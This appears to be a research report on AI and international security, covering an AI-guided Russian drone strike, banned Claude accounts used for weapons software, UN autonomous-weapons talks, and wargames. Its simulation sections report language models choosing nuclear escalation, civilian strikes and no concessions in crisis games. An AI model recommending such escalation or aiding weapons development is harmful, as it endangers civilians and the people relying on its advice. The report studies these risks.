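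On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The *New York Times* published the results of the Ukrainian investigation on 24 August. The findings came from military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

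Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by Nvidia, and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreck of a Russian drone (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get one through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) reports that investigators compared this wreck with those from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

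It is unclear whether the drone chose the people it killed. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the station (Castellanos-Jankiewicz 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). It failed to fly clear of a building and exploded close to where civilians were sheltering. The deaths therefore seem to have resulted from a navigation failure during an attack on a place that humans had selected.

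| | What the evidence establishes | What people infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | A UN panel said the drones could attack without a link to an operator | That they did so and killed someone |
| Bakhmut, 2024 | A named drone maker described the test | That it happened as described and that the drones killed at least two soldiers |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Three civilians died, and Ukrainian investigators say the wreck held an Nvidia computer and recognition software | That the software was choosing the target on that flight |

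Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone was an autonomous weapon depends on how much of the choice of target the software has to make. A person chose the place and the type of object, and the software apparently had to choose the specific object. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone as fully autonomous, which is reasonable for its flight but overstates its autonomy in deciding to attack. The drone's ordinary hardware matters more for the argument about leakage. Russia has not needed frontier models or its own advanced chips to try this kind of weapon, and export controls did not stop it from getting the necessary computer.

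### Weapons programmes that used Claude

Frontier models can help people write weapons software even when the weapon runs on something much simpler. In September 2026 Anthropic described four groups that had used its Claude models this way and said it had banned the accounts.

| Programme | What the users already had | What Claude added | What remained unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided weapons in northern Yemen | Rocket hardware that they could launch | Guidance software, in place of human programmers | That any guided weapon worked |
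| Drone swarm by Russian freelancers | Electronics, programming skills and combat footage | The core software for the swarm | That the swarm had ever flown, and that the Russian state paid for it |
| Anti-torpedo system in China | A system in development and probable links to a defence manufacturer | A specification, a proposal of over 200 pages and parts of the control software | Who the user was, and whether the navy accepted the proposal |
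| Targeting of air defences in China | Apparent links to military research institutes and a separate AI model | About 16 software modules, revised through 12 versions | That any military unit used the software or that its results were accurate |

The Yemeni group was the most ambitious. It was also working on a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km and on a missile with a hypersonic version, which would manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. The group ran several copies of Claude at once for different tasks. It test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon, and does not name an organisation behind it.

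A Russian team designed a drone swarm to select targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval. It tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the group did only ordinary freelance work. Members said they had money from the defence ministry and the Advanced Research Foundation, which The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes as a Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Anthropic could not verify the funding. Whether or not the state funded it, a small team was willing to build such a weapon, but a state programme would be much more likely to produce it in quantity.

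The two Chinese users worked for, or close to, a military that was already strong, so Claude mostly saved them time. One had Claude act as a hostile reviewer and improved the anti-torpedo proposal after each round of criticism. The other's software ranked radars, missile batteries and command posts by value and vulnerability. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. The change shows what the user was thinking about, but it is weak evidence of an actual plan, since Chinese military researchers routinely study a war over Taiwan.

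According to Anthropic, the users in all four cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. The evidence therefore suggests that a group with hardware and some knowledge can use AI in place of some of its software staff, but it does not show that AI lets anyone build a missile. The failed rocket also suggests that testing is still a bottleneck, though engineers can learn a great deal from a failed launch, and a later attempt might work.

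A company can ban users from its AI model, but it cannot take back software they have already written with the model's help. By the time of the bans, the Yemeni group had built simulation tools that work without Claude, and the researcher working on air defences had another model on an internal network.

Anthropic also found a buyer at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look for intermediaries in China and Hong Kong that could supply European-made goods, probably for Russian government and defence customers. AI can therefore help a sanctioned weapons programme look for parts as well as write code.

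These cases come from one company, which can see only its own customers and chose the most notable cases to publish. They can't establish how common such work is, and a report like this would always miss people who use open-weight models on their own computers.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

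Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

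The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia argued the existing laws of war cover these weapons. Russia also raised procedural objections that forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The convention works by consensus, so a single country could block the plan.

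*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, but the outcome matches other reports. Supporters of a treaty first dropped their demand for a binding protocol. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

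Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that a group of government experts would work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might see it less favourably (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

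A binding treaty would also have had to settle how much human control is enough. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgement". France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partially autonomous ones, and holds that a commander's control can vary with the system and the situation. Russia could argue that the Zaporizhzhia drone met a loose reading of either standard, because people had chosen the station and the tanks.

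Violations would also be hard to prove, because inspectors cannot see software by examining a weapon from the outside. Ukrainian investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia code because it was not encrypted, but a government that wanted to hide a banned feature would encrypt its code.

Supporters could pursue a treaty outside the convention, where no single state would have a veto. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after talks under the same convention produced weaker rules. More than 160 countries eventually joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they thought they might need mines.

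## Wargames, interviews and scenario studies

No war has yet involved many states with advanced AI-enabled forces, so battlefield records cannot show how such states would treat each other in a crisis. Researchers have instead run simulated crises with people and, more recently, AI models, and asked security officials what they expect. These methods are good at identifying ways a crisis could go wrong but poor at estimating how often it would.

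### Crises played by people

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew aboard. Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The crew may explain the difference, but Russia might also have been angrier about a second shootdown, regardless of the aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the crew matters by using wargames, in which players act as leaders or commanders in an invented crisis. Teams of national security professionals planned a response after a rival shot down an American military aircraft. Lin-Greenberg randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew, kept everything else the same, and repeated the game several times with new players.

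*The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes wargames in which every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, while no team that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result. Lin-Greenberg argues that losing a drone gives leaders less reason to weaken the enemy's forces and makes them less angry. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard.

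The split between the teams is striking, but it comes from a small number of games about one kind of event, the loss of a drone. By contrast, a government may have dead soldiers to avenge after drones burn its air base, and it would hardly care that the attacking aircraft had no pilots.

Drones also make leaders readier to use force. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025), a book that grew out of this research, argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each clash less likely to escalate. The net effect on escalation depends on the size of each change. If drones led to four times as many clashes but cut the chance of escalation in each from 8% to 2%, the expected number of escalations would stay the same. The wargames tested how people respond to a clash, but not how many more clashes drones would cause.

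A game run by RAND, an American research organisation, gave a more worrying result. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a future crisis in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies, in which both sides had many autonomous systems. Players signalled resolve by choosing how much freedom to give the machines. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. The extreme version of this fear is a "flash war", a term that appears in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*.

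The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the games tested different things. Lin-Greenberg's teams had time to discuss a loss and decide that losing a machine with no crew did not justify a war. In RAND's game, machines could act before anyone had held that discussion. A small state's leaders might therefore show restraint after losing a remotely piloted drone, but lose the chance to do so once autonomous drones replace those aircraft.

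RAND's players also found that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's result, since an enemy that expects no retaliation for shooting down a drone has less reason to hold its fire. But RAND's exercise had no comparison group without autonomous systems, so it can't show how much those systems increased the risk. Wong and colleagues recommended more games, covering other scenarios and new ways of using the systems.

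### Crises played by AI models

AI models can play hundreds of games for the cost of one wargame with senior officers. The results are fairly direct evidence of what a model might recommend to a government that consulted it. They are much weaker evidence of how governments would act, because a model has learned from people's writing about war but would not suffer the consequences of losing one.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each game, copies of one model led eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running ten games with each in each of three scenarios.

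In the scenario that began without any conflict, military capacity grew as steadily as in the other two, although the nations could have disarmed. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, chose nuclear escalation in about 0.2% of its actions in that scenario. Because the eight nations took so many actions, this came to slightly more than one nuclear escalation per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear escalation about 7% of the time.

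Those models are now very old, but later ones also made legally troubling choices. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models and counted strikes on civilian targets. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 per game and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. A score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 later on. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, and an army that adopts such a model without testing it may also adopt its tendency to choose civilian targets.

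The most detailed nuclear simulation is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, all between two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

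The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it won three-quarters of these games and lost every game without a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of the others. A government that tested such a model only in slow-moving crises would form a dangerously wrong impression of it. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, however, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

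Payne's simulation also included accidents. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning or a wider campaign of nuclear strikes, which were already so close to all-out war that an accident was enough to cause it.

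Payne's scenarios may have encouraged some of this behaviour. Every game produced a winner, which gave a losing side little reason to settle. In the games about a rising and a declining power, the scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne reports that models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in all of these games, and treats this as support for theories of preventive war. But the models were repeating part of their instructions, so the result adds little to the historical evidence for preventive motives. It is still odd that no model tried even a minimal concession in more than 300 turns.

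Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. They gave eight models 76 scenarios about escalation, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times. All eight chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers and threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

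Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions in each. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from different models, Payne's more dramatic scenarios and the interaction between rivals. A low rate in single answers is therefore weak evidence that nuclear use is unlikely over a long crisis.

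The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

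Another part of the benchmark shows why AI models are poor stand-ins for governments. In 25 scenarios, the models had to decide whether a country without nuclear weapons would seek them, and they nearly always answered no. The countries included South Africa, which built six nuclear bombs. The models seem to have given the responsible answer instead of predicting what a frightened government would do, so simulations like this would be a bad way to forecast which states will seek a new weapon.

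Nobody has a good explanation of why models escalate in some settings and not others. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models learned from scholarly writing that pays more attention to how wars escalate than to how they calm down, but this is untested. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear-armed nations with a border dispute, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they don't know the answer.

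### Games with more than two sides

Payne's games always had two sides, so they cannot test whether a multipolar world would be more dangerous than a bipolar one. Rivera and colleagues used eight nations but did not rerun the games with fewer. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated the dispute over Greenland with six roles: the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. All eight models tested escalated more when the instructions encouraged coercion, but the study did not vary the number of roles.

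Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, compared two-player games with three-player games. Copies of one model played each other, and in each round every player chose to attack or do nothing. The game ended when anyone attacked or after ten rounds, a limit the players did not know about. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking while the others did nothing, peace for everyone, a war in which everyone attacked, and doing nothing while someone else attacked.

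| Version of the game | Games ending in war, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Two players | 52 (65%) |
| Three players | 65 (81%) |
| Two players who could send public messages | 34 (43%) |
| Two players who knew there were exactly ten rounds | 80 (100%) |

Players were more likely to attack in the three-player games than in the two-player games. According to Chupilkin's counts, 149 of the 240 players (62%) attacked in the three-player games, compared with 79 of the 160 (49%) in the two-player games. The extra wars therefore did not come only from having one more player who could start one. Claude Sonnet never went to war in the basic two-player game but had wars in 30% of its three-player games.

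This is the only result here from a direct test of how the number of sides matters, and it supports the pessimists. But the game differs greatly from international politics. An attack had no particular target, so a player could not help a friend, join a coalition or turn against the strongest rival. Waltz disagreed with Deutsch and Singer about exactly these choices. All players were equally strong, and none could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate later. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states.

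Letting two players exchange messages also reduced war by more than adding a third player increased it. Real governments communicate constantly, though not always honestly. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time, so the results do not show whether three players who could communicate would have been less likely to go to war than two who could not.

AI models took the place of leaders in Chupilkin's, Rivera's and Payne's games, but the multipolar claim is mainly about human governments whose armed forces use AI. RAND's game was closer to that situation, but neither it nor the other studies compared a world with a few AI-armed states to one with many.

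### What security experts expect

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study for OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior American security officials and researchers. Interviewees often named armed forces' adoption of AI as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

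None of the interviewees expressed confidence that they could predict the future of AI and security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Such deep uncertainty among people with access to good information is a reason to distrust any confident forecast, including one that AI will spread power more widely.

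The agreement about adoption deserves some weight because several interviewees had tried to change large military organisations themselves. But the paper does not report how many held each view. Its acknowledgements list 18 people who spoke with the team, including OpenAI's own chief economist and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity makes much the same point, so the interviews do not independently confirm it. All 18 worked for American institutions. Turkish, Iranian or Ethiopian officials might have said more about what a weaker army can do with imported technology.

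*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The papers differ on what makes the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) dangerous. AGI is roughly AI that can do most important mental tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps expects the most dangerous time to be a long period before AGI arrives, when governments must guess how close their rivals are, so she suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors skip safety and security work to stay ahead.

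Their disagreement depends partly on whether governments could race quickly and still be open about their progress. Governments that believe they are racing usually have strong reasons to hide their progress, so Brundage seems to have the better case unless an agreement requires openness.

James Fearon, whose theory of preventive war appears earlier in this report, doubts that AGI would let any state defeat a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once, in an operation it could never rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

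Karl Mueller adds that a government might attack because it wrongly believes its rival is about to make its nuclear weapons useless. War could therefore break out over the technology even if Fearon is right about it. Mueller suggests that a leading state protect its AI facilities, threaten retaliation or offer rivals benefits such as shared technology. Threats would do little to deter covert sabotage if the victim could not identify the attacker.

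Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". Its members would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or watermarks, and could exclude companies that refused from valuable markets. Such a cartel might reduce mistrust among its members. It would also strengthen the suppliers' hold over countries that depend on them, and the result would be closer to a tiered order than to broad multipolarity.

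### Forecasts of the international order

Forecasts of who will hold power differ even more. Chatham House's 2026 paper on defence and dual-use investment warns of a more multipolar and fragmented AI market. The Chinese scholar Cuihong Cai wrote in 2025 about a quasi-multipolar security order, a phrase that suggests several important powers that are not fully equal. These two forecasts support each other less than their shared use of "multipolar" implies, because a market with many suppliers need not produce many great powers.

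Other writers expect one state to gain a large lead over the others. Pruet and colleagues cite *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, as works in which rapid progress makes even a small lead decisive. In RAND's 2025 scenarios of how AGI could affect the rise and fall of nations, the United States or China might gain a large advantage if a few projects control development, while wider development could spread power among more states and private groups.

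Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether AI's military value will grow gradually or in sudden jumps, and about how much computing power a country will need to benefit. Different combinations of these assumptions lead to very different outcomes.

| | Modest computing power is enough | Enormous computing power is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual gains** | Many states keep up, and adoption decides who benefits most | The United States and China lead, and others depend on them |
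| **Sudden gains** | Many states, and perhaps small groups, gain dangerous abilities at about the same time | One state may become dominant unless its rivals stop it |

Preventive war is most likely in the bottom right corner because, as Pruet and colleagues point out, a state that is behind has more reason to attack when it expects its rival's gains to be sudden. The danger in the bottom left corner is that a government might face new threats from many directions before it has defences against any of them.

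Computing power is needed to run models as well as to train them, so Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly its government could take over that capacity in an emergency. A country whose chips are spread across thousands of private offices might be slower to use them in a war than one with a smaller but centralised supply.

Steady progress in AI could produce an abrupt advantage on the battlefield. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military planner considering an attractive move, such as shifting supplies to a new port, that leads to disaster only twelve decisions later. A planner that can see eleven decisions ahead will make the move, while one that can see twelve will avoid it or lure an opponent into it.

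If Fearon is right, even a sudden lead might not bring dominance over nuclear-armed states. Pruet and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty with a scenario, which they do not present as a prediction, in which the protection that nuclear weapons give could weaken. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040, and missile submarines might no longer be able to hide. The great majority of states have no nuclear weapons and would lack this protection whether or not submarines could still hide.
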